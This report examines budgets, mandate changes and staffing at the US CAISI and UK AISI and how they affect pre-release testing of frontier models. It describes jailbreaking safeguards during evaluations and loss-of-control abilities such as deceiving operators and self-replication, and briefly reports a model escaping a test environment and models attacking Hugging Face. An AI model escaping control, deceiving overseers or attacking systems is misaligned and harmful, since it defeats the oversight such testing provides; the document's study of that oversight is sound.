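# Budget Cuts and Changes of Mandate at Government AI Testing Bodies, and Their Effect on Oversight of New Models

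## How governments test AI models and what the work depends on

Several governments run offices that test advanced AI models, often before the developers release them. Their staff measure what a model can do in areas where it could cause serious harm, for example by helping someone break into a computer network or make a pathogen, and they try to get around the safeguards meant to prevent this. A structured test of this kind is called an evaluation, and when an outside body carries it out before release, it is called pre-deployment testing. Most of the work concerns frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability available at the time.

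The American office is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Department of Commerce. It has had three names: the AI Safety Institute (US AISI) from 2023, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) from autumn 2026. CAISI here refers to the office at any time since June 2025. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

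Politicians can weaken either office without abolishing it, and often without cutting its budget. In the United States, the problem has mostly been frozen funding and lost authority rather than a cut in appropriations.

### Two offices, founded in the same week

The British office began as a start-up inside government. Ministers created the AI Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 to build a team that could evaluate the risks of frontier models, and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, according to Markson in *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’*. Donelan (2023), then science secretary, told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* that the Prime Minister had announced a permanent successor on 26 October. The successor opened on 2 November within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

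The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives two reasons for government testing. Most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Tests that bear on national security also need very sensitive knowledge, which governments have and companies do not. The document also says that the institute would not be a regulator, declare any system safe, or be responsible for release decisions.

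The United States acted within days of the United Kingdom. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and two days later the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) announced a new institute to lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, particularly the evaluation of the most advanced models. NIST, which hosts the institute, develops measurement methods and technical standards and is not a regulator either.

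Neither office can compel a developer to submit a model. The closest requirement was section 4.2 of the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), which directed the Commerce Secretary to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. Companies had to describe their training plans, the protection of their model weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's output) and the results of their own red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the Secretary set other conditions, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The order did not require companies to submit the models themselves, and it is no longer in force.

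According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, and no statute sets out its responsibilities. UK AISI also lacks direct regulatory powers, although Transformer credits it with more influence across its own government. Because CAISI's responsibilities come from the commerce secretary rather than from a statute, the secretary can also take them away.

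### One evaluation, from agreement to publication

An evaluation before release starts with the developer's consent. On 29 August 2024 US AISI announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding. All pre-deployment testing by US AISI and UK AISI depends on voluntary agreements of this sort, and a company can decline to use them. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had refused to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although UK AISI had tested the model's predecessor.

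Governments can also renegotiate the terms. By the time CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testing bodies don't need a developer's permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but they usually have to wait until the models are released.

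Next the office decides which models to test. In its first year, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) picked systems that seemed likely to match or surpass the best then available, judging partly by how much computing went into training them. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* acknowledges that this approach could miss other dangerous systems. A government can instead set the selection rule itself, as the US executive order of 2 June 2026 did with a classified threshold for cyber capability.

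How much a test can reveal also depends on the tester's access to the model. The public version of a model refuses many harmful requests, so a tester who sees only that version cannot tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or is only refusing to use it. UK AISI therefore wants a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, alongside the version the public will get. It also wants to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen tasks. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST, and the 2026 agreements allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies may take part through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. Much of this depends on government decisions, because officials have to provide the cleared staff and secure facilities, and an agency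 can withdraw its experts.

The two offices jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024. They asked it questions, gave it software tools and tasks to complete as an agent (a system that takes a series of steps by itself), had scientists watch it operate, and tried to break its safeguards. To test cyber capability, UK AISI often uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the agent must find a string of text hidden in a target computer system.

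The results in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* give an idea of what such a test yields:

- In cyber, the model solved 32.5 per cent of US AISI's 40 public challenges, against 35 per cent for the best comparison model. On a set of 40 that is a difference of one task. On the British challenges at "cybersecurity apprentice" level it solved 36 per cent, against 29 per cent.
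- In biology, it mostly scored well below human experts on multiple-choice research questions. Access to bioinformatics tools raised its score, at times above the experts'.
- In software and AI development, US AISI had it improve other machine-learning models. It averaged 57 per cent of the best improvement humans had achieved, against 48 per cent for the best comparison model.
- On safeguards, both offices got past the versions they tested with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse.

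Both offices called the findings preliminary because their time and resources were limited, and warned that smaller differences might fall within the margin of error.

Evaluators treat chemistry and biology similarly because they fear that in both fields a model could help people make weapons they could not otherwise make. Testing that directly would be dangerous, so evaluators use harmless proxy tasks. They can also run "uplift" studies, which compare people using the model with people using only existing tools such as internet search. Loss of control is a different risk because it does not require a malicious user. In 2023, the UK government listed the abilities to look for in a model: deceiving human operators, copying itself without human help, and adapting to attempts to intervene.

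An office's scope is the set of models and risks it may or must assess, and its superiors can change that scope with an instruction. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists CAISI's current duties, which direct it to "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Loss of control is not among the examples, though the wording does not rule it out.

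Scores become useful to a government once someone has decided what they should lead to. Capability tiers serve this purpose. A tier is a level of ability in one risk area, and it determines whether an office tests a model and how closely. For example, an office might sort its cyber challenges by the human skill they demand, from apprentice to expert. A model that solves only apprentice tasks would get a few days of automated testing, while one that starts to solve expert tasks would get weeks of attention from human specialists. If a minister then ordered the office to look only at models in the expert tier, it would no longer test any model below that tier, even with the same staff and money. UK AISI has said that it wants to fix in advance which results count as crossing a threshold, and that crossing one should trigger action to reduce the risk, but it described this as work in progress.

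All this takes people, computing and time. UK AISI grades its own effort in three steps:

| Level of testing | What it involves | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many risk areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Manual work to draw out abilities, new attacks on safeguards, some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, possibly uplift studies | Several weeks |

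A worrying result at one level of testing triggers the next, deeper level. The light tests have low accuracy, and how often they would miss something that a deeper test would catch is still an open question for the UK AI Security Institute. An office that is short of staff or time may never run the deeper tests.

The staff are hard to replace quickly. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a December 2025 recruitment notice, is aimed at AI research engineers, cyber experts, biosecurity experts and structural biologists, among others. In an early progress report, the UK AI Safety Institute counted 23 technical researchers and hoped for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. Staff also do much of their work before a model arrives. UK AISI designs its tests and drafts the form of its report in advance so that it can start as soon as it gets access. A hiring freeze or a round of dismissals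 may therefore have little visible effect on the current test but do considerable harm to later ones. Testing also requires computing power to fine-tune models and run them repeatedly with different prompts and tools, and a government can delay this work by withholding money.

The findings go to the developer, ideally while there is still time to act on them. Anthropic had the results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet before it released the model. Later, both offices tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system for spotting and blocking jailbreaks, before the release of models such as Claude Opus 4. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic says this work helped it strengthen its defences. This is a developer's account of its own partnership, but it describes the main practical benefit of testing before release. Political superiors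 can remove that benefit without cancelling any tests, for instance by insisting on clearing the findings first, so that they reach the company too late.

Publication is the last step, and it has always been incomplete. The report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared on 19 November 2024, four weeks after the model's release, and UK AISI left out its own biology findings. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. An order to stop publishing, such as the one Transformer reports from June 2026, prevents outsiders from checking what the office tests and how well, even if testing continues.

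### Budget calendars and mid-cycle changes

In the United States, funding an office can involve two separate acts of Congress. An authorization sets up a programme in law and states how much Congress may provide. An appropriation provides the money, normally for one fiscal year, which runs from 1 October to 30 September. An authorization provides no money by itself, but an office can receive appropriations without a founding statute, as CAISI does. Its allocation is 10 million dollars a year, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Appropriated money also has to pass through the executive branch before an office can spend it, and a delay there can freeze the funds without changing the amount Congress voted.

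In Britain the Treasury sets departmental budgets for several years at a time in a spending review. The Chancellor can adjust them in the annual Budget, and each department then divides its share among its offices.

The legislature, the press and the testing office expect decisions about money at scheduled times, and can argue over them then. A mid-cycle change is a change in funding, mandate or leadership that comes between those times, while evaluators are testing models or developers are about to release them. Pre-deployment testing lasts days or weeks, so an interruption that seems short compared with a fiscal year can take up the whole period in which a developer could still have fixed a fault before launch.

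### Timeline, 2023 to November 2026

- **April 2023:** The UK government creates the AI Foundation Model Taskforce.
- **September 2023:** It renames the team the Frontier AI Taskforce.
- **26 October 2023:** The Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announces the UK AI Safety Institute.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **1 November 2023:** The Commerce Department announces US AISI.
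- **2 November 2023:** UK AISI opens.
- **29 August 2024:** US AISI announces agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- **19 November 2024:** US AISI and UK AISI publish their joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
- **5 December 2024:** OpenAI releases o1 after a joint test, which NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes.
- **14 February 2025:** The UK AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
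- **June 2025:** US AISI becomes CAISI.
- **April 2026:** The White House removes Collin Burns as head of CAISI four days into his tenure, Transformer reports.
- **5 May 2026:** CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- **May 2026:** The Commerce Department takes details of those agreements off its website, Transformer reports.
- **2 June 2026:** A US executive order introduces the "covered frontier model".
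- **June 2026:** The administration stops CAISI from publishing its model assessments, Transformer reports.
- **August 2026:** Congress begins asking why the reports have stopped, according to the Associated Press.
- **10 September 2026:** Ticong reports Anthropic's refusal of a UK pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.1.
- **29 September 2026:** President Trump and technology executives sign the voluntary White House Accord.
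- **Autumn 2026:** CAISI becomes CAISSI.
- **4 October 2026:** Trump announces a Super Intelligence Force, as told in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.
- **8 November 2026:** The Associated Press reports a recent request that the office's officials report informally to a White House office.

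## Budgets in Washington and London

Congress kept CAISI's budget at $10 million a year from fiscal 2024 through fiscal 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Over those years the office took on more companies and more demanding models, and its funding did not keep up with the work. In October 2026 the British government promised an extra £120 million to UK AISI, whose budget was already several times larger than CAISI's.

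CAISI's budget is frozen in the sense that its appropriation has stayed at the same figure from year to year. "Frozen" can also mean that officials held back money Congress had already voted. The evidence for that is weaker, and it concerns NIST's whole AI programme, of which CAISI is only a part.

### Three years at $10 million

CAISI is funded from NIST's research account. Congress sets the amount in an explanatory statement that accompanies the spending law, and directs agencies to follow that statement. For fiscal 2026, the statement reserves "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and allows "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. CAISI's share therefore has no minimum. NIST could give CAISI $8 million, put the other $2 million into a different AI project, and arguably still be following the statement.

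The appropriation divided by the number of companies that have agreed to testing gives a rough measure of the strain. It fell from $5 million per company in August 2024, when only Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed, to $2 million by May 2026, when five companies had. The amount available per company is smaller than these figures, because CAISI also does work unrelated to the agreements, such as analysing Chinese models.

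The office has had one other source of money, a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects at federal agencies. Transformer reports that CAISI is spreading the loan over two years, which brings its funding this year to about $15 million. A loan is a weak substitute for an appropriation because it runs out and doesn't raise the baseline Congress uses for the next budget. An office can sensibly spend such money on computing time, but hiring permanent staff with it would be risky.

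### What the White House requested and what Congress provided

The Trump administration has twice tried to cut NIST's budget. For fiscal 2026 it sought $325 million less than the agency had received in 2025, MeriTalk reported. Congress instead raised NIST's total from $1.157 billion to $1.847 billion. The House passed the final bill by 397 votes to 28 on 8 January 2026, and the Senate passed it a week later by 82 to 15.

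Nearly all of that rise went to projects that members of Congress had picked, many of them building projects outside the agency. Without these projects, NIST's total grew by only $27 million, and funding for its laboratory programmes, which include CAISI, fell by $13 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). CAISI's own funding stayed at $10 million.

| Millions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027, White House request | 2027, House bill |
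|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory programmes | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Industrial programmes | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| NIST's own buildings | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Projects picked by members of Congress | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| **NIST total** | **1,157.0** | **1,847.1** | **854.0** | **1,299.8** |
| CAISI (within laboratory programmes) | 10 | up to 10 | 27 | no separate figure |

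For fiscal 2027 the administration proposed a much deeper cut to NIST ($993 million) and a large increase for CAISI. Two-thirds of the cut would come from ending the projects picked by members of Congress. Another $175 million would come from abolishing the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centres that advise small manufacturers. The laboratory programmes would lose $115 million.

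NIST's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) proposes raising CAISI's funding by about $16 million, from a base of $11 million to $27 million. The base is slightly above the $10 million in the explanatory statement. Of the new money, $11 million would go to rapid testing of American and foreign models for capabilities, weaknesses and national security threats. The other $5 million would pay for research and for publishing evaluations. AI is the only programme in the NIST request with an increase. Quantum research would lose 32 per cent and biotechnology 35 per cent.

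The biotechnology cut matters a little for testing. NIST wants CAISI to look for chemical and biological threats in AI models, but the same budget would cut funding for NIST's biotechnology research by a third. The request keeps all 150 biotechnology posts, so CAISI could still consult the agency's biologists, though they would have less to spend on contracts, equipment and supplies.

NIST's budget submission puts the CAISI request at $27 million, while Gates and Szakal put it at $28 million. Gates and Szakal seem to have credited CAISI with the whole $17 million proposed increase in AI spending across NIST. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), only $16.1 million of that increase would expand CAISI, and about $0.9 million is an adjustment for existing costs.

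Whichever figure is right, CAISI had not received the increase by mid-November 2026. The House Appropriations Committee sent its bill to the full House on 15 May. The bill restored the manufacturing programme but gave the laboratories even less than the White House had requested. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee released its own version, which provides $81.1 billion for all the departments and agencies it covers, according to the committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The committee's chair, Susan Collins, had not announced when the committee would debate its bills, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

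Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October, so the government is running on a stopgap law, called a continuing resolution, which expires on 11 December. The stopgap funds military construction largely at 2026 levels, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). If NIST is on the same terms, CAISI has about $2 million for the first ten weeks of the fiscal year. Stopgap laws also generally prevent agencies from starting new activities, so CAISI would find it hard to begin its planned expansion.

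In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations, including Carnegie Mellon University and the software company Workday, asked House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and CAISI, but did not name a figure. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the office more money, the Associated Press reports. A House bill would authorize $20 million a year, though its sponsor thinks closer to $100 million is needed.

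### Money voted and money spent

Congress settled the fiscal 2026 budget late. The fiscal year began on 1 October 2025, a record-long government shutdown followed, and the Senate did not pass the final bill until 15 January. Agencies then had 45 days to send Congress a spending plan. In the budget timeline that Gates and Szakal presented, the executive branch also reviews NIST's plan. Even if that review is not delayed, about five months of the fiscal year could pass before NIST has a settled plan.

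NIST's accounts for the previous year, fiscal 2025, contain a more specific sign of trouble. The agency obligated (legally committed, for example by signing contracts) only 75 per cent of its AI money, or $38.2 million of $51.0 million, compared with 97 per cent of its quantum money and 98 per cent of its biotechnology money.

Staffing in all three programmes was about 83 per cent of authorised posts, according to NIST's figures, so vacancies don't explain the gap. Something else slowed spending on AI in particular. In fiscal 2025 the president changed and the office was converted from US AISI to CAISI. Managers may have held off on contracts until they knew what the office was for, and officials above them may have withheld approval. The accounts don't show whether either happened. They also don't separate CAISI from the rest of NIST's AI work, so they don't prove that CAISI itself was short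 of money.

NIST planned to obligate $70.0 million on AI in fiscal 2026 against $56.0 million in new appropriations. Most of the difference was unspent money carried over from earlier years. But money that arrives a year late cannot pay for pre-release tests of models that have already come out.

Something similar has happened on a larger scale at the National Science Foundation. In July 2026, members of Congress asked the White House science adviser about nearly $1 billion in delayed grants at the foundation and large gaps between its planned spending and its actual allocations (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The adviser replied that he did not know the details. The foundation and NIST are separate agencies, so this isn't evidence about CAISI.

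### The British budget

The British government announced its funding increase on 24 October 2026, four days before the annual Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises "an additional £120 million investment" in UK AISI for testing new systems, research and technical standards. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirms that the Chancellor, John Healey, included the money in the Budget.

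The Treasury did not say what period the £120 million covers, so it is unclear how much UK AISI will have in any one year. It did give a period for other items in the same package, such as £23 million for the AI Economics Institute "over the next three years". techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology industry's trade association, also lists the £120 million without a period.

The Treasury's announcement also leaves out how much UK AISI was already due to receive from the science department under the 2025 spending review. Press comparisons with CAISI, explained below, imply a budget of roughly £60 million to £67 million a year before the increase. On that basis, £120 million spread evenly over three years would raise the institute's annual budget by about two-thirds. Receiving it all in one year would nearly triple the budget for that year.

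Ministers decided on the increase after a series of incidents. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security breaches during testing, and two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* lists both as part of the background. The wider package addresses the same worry with £165 million for protection against biological threats and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

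The trade association techUK had also asked for more money for UK AISI in its submission before the Budget, and called the increase a "welcome win". Companies that build or sell AI benefit from competent government testing because customers are more likely to trust a product that an outside body has examined.

Although the Budget is a scheduled event, the increase falls between spending reviews, which shows that a government can use the same flexibility to expand an office as to weaken one. Money added this way may be easier to withdraw than money in a multi-year settlement, especially when the government has not said how long it will last.

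### Six times or eight times CAISI's budget

In 2026, Transformer reported that UK AISI's funding was almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press put it at about eight times. Neither news report gives the British sum.

The two figures for CAISI differ mostly because Transformer includes this year's half of the loan, for a total of about $15 million, while the Associated Press counts only the $10 million appropriation.

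| Report | CAISI funding used | British budget relative to CAISI's | British budget this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | about $15 million | almost 6 times | just under $90 million |
| Associated Press | $10 million | about 8 times | about $80 million |

The remaining gap is small enough to come from rounding and exchange rates. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News, October 2026) converted £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, $80 million to $90 million is about £60 million to £67 million.

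The sixfold ratio is better for comparing what the two offices can do this year, since CAISI can spend the loan on testing, while the eightfold ratio better reflects what each country has committed to keep paying. Both ratios probably leave out the October increase. If that money is spread over three years, the British budget would rise to about 14 times CAISI's appropriation.

Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. With six times the money, the British office has up to twice as much per employee. British technical salaries are usually lower than American ones, so much of this extra money is probably available for computing, contractors and outside research.

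### What a flat budget buys

Ordinary inflation only slightly reduces the value of a budget that stays at $10 million. NIST allowed for a 1.7 per cent rise in the costs of its AI programme for 2027, which would be $170,000 on a budget of that size. The cost of testing the newest models can rise far faster, and new models arrive several times in a budget year.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into an index of model capability. The leading model on this index changed 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. One annual budget therefore has to cover testing for about seven leading models in succession. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., November 2025) estimated that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) rises 3- to 18-fold a year.

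If an office sets aside $700,000 a year for running models, and one full run of its tests on a leading model costs $20,000, it can afford 35 runs, or five for each of the year's seven leading models. It needs several runs per model to cover versions with and without safeguards. If the cost of a run rises while the budget stays the same, the office can afford fewer runs.

| | Cost of one run, rising 3-fold | Runs it can afford | Cost of one run, rising 18-fold | Runs it can afford |
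|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $20,000 | 35 | $20,000 | 35 |
| After one year | $60,000 | about 12 | $360,000 | about 2 |
| After two years | $180,000 | about 4 | $6.48 million | about a tenth of one |

Even at the low end of the range, after two years the office can test only four of the seven leading models, once each. It would need $6.3 million for computing alone to go back to 35 runs. At the high end it would need $227 million, more than 20 times CAISI's whole appropriation. No testing office would pay that, and costs may well not rise 18-fold two years in a row.

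The $700,000 and $20,000 figures are invented for illustration and are not estimates of CAISI's costs. An office can soften the effect by using fewer questions, saving its most expensive tests for models that do well on cheap ones, or asking developers to cover the cost of running their own models. In a similar arrangement, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to give Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Such support lets an office run more tests, but also makes it more dependent on the companies it is supposed to check.

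NIST itself expects to keep publishing test results if its funding stays flat. Without the increase it requested, it projects four published reports on frontier models in 2027, rising to five a year from 2029. With the increase, it projects eight in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029. These targets are a weak check on the illustration because they cover the number of reports, not the depth of the testing, and because NIST submitted them before the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June 2026.

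Salaries follow a very different pattern from computing costs. In its request, NIST assumes no general pay rise in 2027. Salaries and benefits account for about $5.1 million of the proposed $16.1 million increase, or a little under a third. The rest would pay for research contracts, equipment, outside services and other running costs. When a budget stays flat and managers want to keep their staff, they have to take the savings from these non-staff costs. The office then keeps experts who know how to test a model but cannot afford to run all the tests they would like.

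### Recruiting on government pay

Keeping those experts is also difficult. On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, testified before the House science committee. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill to put CAISI into law, asked him whether CAISI had enough resources. Kratsios answered that it "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported.

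Kratsios gave recruitment as his main reason. He said government has trouble hiring in general, and more trouble hiring people who can test and evaluate AI models, because they could easily earn more at a private company. He wanted CAISI to attract talented people for "tours of duty", limited periods of government service, and said this takes money.

OpenAI had disclosed that week that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Obernolte cited the disclosure as proof that CAISI's work was urgent. Kratsios's answer matters somewhat because the administration he spoke for wanted to cut NIST's overall funding by more than half. He told the same hearing that total federal funding for science would fall in 2027. His support for CAISI matched the budget request, which had already singled the office out for an increase, and did not commit the White House to a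 larger sum.

The request would create 34 posts at CAISI, including ten for AI research and evaluation scientists and two for specialists in offensive cyber operations. Except for three support posts, each would pay either $143,913 or $169,279 a year. None of the job titles mentions biology or chemistry, although some of the evaluation scientists could come from those fields.

More posts would spread the work among more people, but they would not close the gap with private pay that Kratsios described. Tours of duty partly help, since some people may accept a lower salary for two years but not for a whole career. But experienced testers also leave regularly under this system, so the office has to recruit and train replacements to stay at the same strength.

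To allow for slow hiring, NIST assumed that its 34 new posts would be vacant for a quarter of the time in fiscal 2027 and so provide the work of only 25 full-time employees. The stopgap law covers the first ten weeks of that year, and each further week without a full-year appropriation makes even 25 harder to reach.

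## What the 2025 mandate changes removed and added

A government can change an office's duties much faster than its budget. In the first half of 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had shaped US AISI's early work, the British science secretary renamed UK AISI and removed bias from its remit, and the US commerce secretary renamed US AISI and gave it a new list of duties. All three acted by order or announcement, without a legislative vote.

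Both offices kept testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The largest loss was in the United States, where the government stopped requiring companies to report on models in development.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

President Biden's order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president make demands of private companies for national defence. Section 4.2 applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that was very good, or could easily become very good, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. It gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful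 cyber attacks; and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards against these uses still met the definition, so a developer could not avoid Section 4.2 by training its model to refuse.

Nobody can measure a model's abilities before training it, so the order used its threshold of 10²⁶ operations as a stand-in. Companies also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the threshold for models in 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, but a reportable cluster could plausibly train a reportable model within weeks.

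Companies had to report on an ongoing basis, beginning with their plans. The Commerce Department could therefore learn of a model before it existed, whereas a voluntary test begins only when a developer has something to hand over. NIST was to write guidance on red-teaming, and companies would then report how their models did in tests based on it. Until the guidance was ready, they had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on four subjects:

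- help with biological weapons for people who do not work for a state
- the discovery and exploitation of software flaws
- the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- self-replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself

The order required companies to report these tests but not to run them. A company that had never checked whether its model could copy itself had nothing to report about that. Companies also did not have to submit their models, so officials could not use the order to repeat the reported tests.

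The order also directed the Commerce Secretary to propose rules that would have required American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models on the providers' computers.

### What ended with the order and what survived

Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, as one of his first acts on returning to office (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*). This ended the order's requirement that companies tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their own tests.

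US AISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic survived because they depended on the companies' consent, not on the order. More than a year later, both companies still had relationships with the office that dated from the Biden administration, and the office was still the main government body testing models before release, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June 2026 Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. The office also survived. By the order's first anniversary, it had staff and a consortium of about 280 members, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce, and revoking the order did not dissolve either.

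But voluntary agreements cover fewer companies. The reporting duty had applied to every developer above the threshold, and when it ended, only two companies had announced agreements. For more than 15 months after that, until the agreements of May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had no duty to report under the order and no announced agreement to give the office access to their models.

### From US AISI to CAISI, duty by duty

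Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned US AISI into CAISI on 3 June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) sets out six duties for the new centre. The table compares them with the tasks that the department announced for US AISI in November 2023. The tasks on discrimination and privacy come from *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a summary of that announcement by the law firm Akin Gump.

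| | US AISI, November 2023 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Evaluate the most advanced models; provide test environments for researchers | Make voluntary agreements with developers; lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks |
| Risks named | "Emerging AI risks" and "known impacts" | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Standards | Safety, security and testing of models | Security guidelines; voluntary industry standards |
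| AI-generated content | Standards for proving where it came from | Not listed |
| Discrimination and privacy | Reduce algorithmic discrimination; support AI that preserves privacy | Not listed |
| Partners | Universities, industry, government and civil society | Developers, private evaluators, and defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
| Foreign models | Not listed | Compare American and adversary systems; track the use of foreign AI; look for backdoors and foreign influence |
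| Other governments | Coordinate with allied institutes | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation; secure US dominance of AI standards |

(A backdoor is a hidden feature that lets someone who knows about it change how a system behaves.)

Lutnick kept the core of the testing programme, including the work on cyber and biological risks and the voluntary agreements with developers. The office also stayed inside NIST, close to the agency's other technical staff.

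Lutnick's statement uses the word "safety" only in the office's old name. A year earlier, NIST had based US AISI's strategy on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The change of wording could matter most for loss of control, which Biden's order had covered twice, in the definition of a dual-use model and in the interim reports on self-replication. Under Lutnick's wording, a sceptical official could argue that nobody has demonstrated the risk. That argument became harder to make in August 2026, when the Chinese model Kimi K3 escaped a testing environment and reached the open internet, according to a letter to Lutnick from the minority members of a House committee on the Chinese Communist Party (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

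Unlike the other five duties, the duty to resist foreign regulation requires a testing office to argue for a policy. If CAISI found that an American model's safeguards failed easily, a foreign regulator could cite the finding as a reason to make testing compulsory, and CAISI would then have to oppose a rule that its own evidence supported. The office is also meant to be industry's main contact in government, so it is expected to help the companies it tests.

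Lutnick justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that standards would no longer limit innovators. But US AISI never had any regulatory power to limit them, and the reporting duty had already ended in January. Carvao (2025) called the statement somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick promised both to hold AI systems to national security standards and to stop such standards from limiting innovators. He read the change as a shift of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

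### Testing Chinese models for censorship

The White House's AI Action Plan added to CAISI's duties in July 2025. According to Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, the plan directed CAISI to research frontier models from China "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". This was much more specific than Lutnick's earlier request for work on "malign foreign influence".

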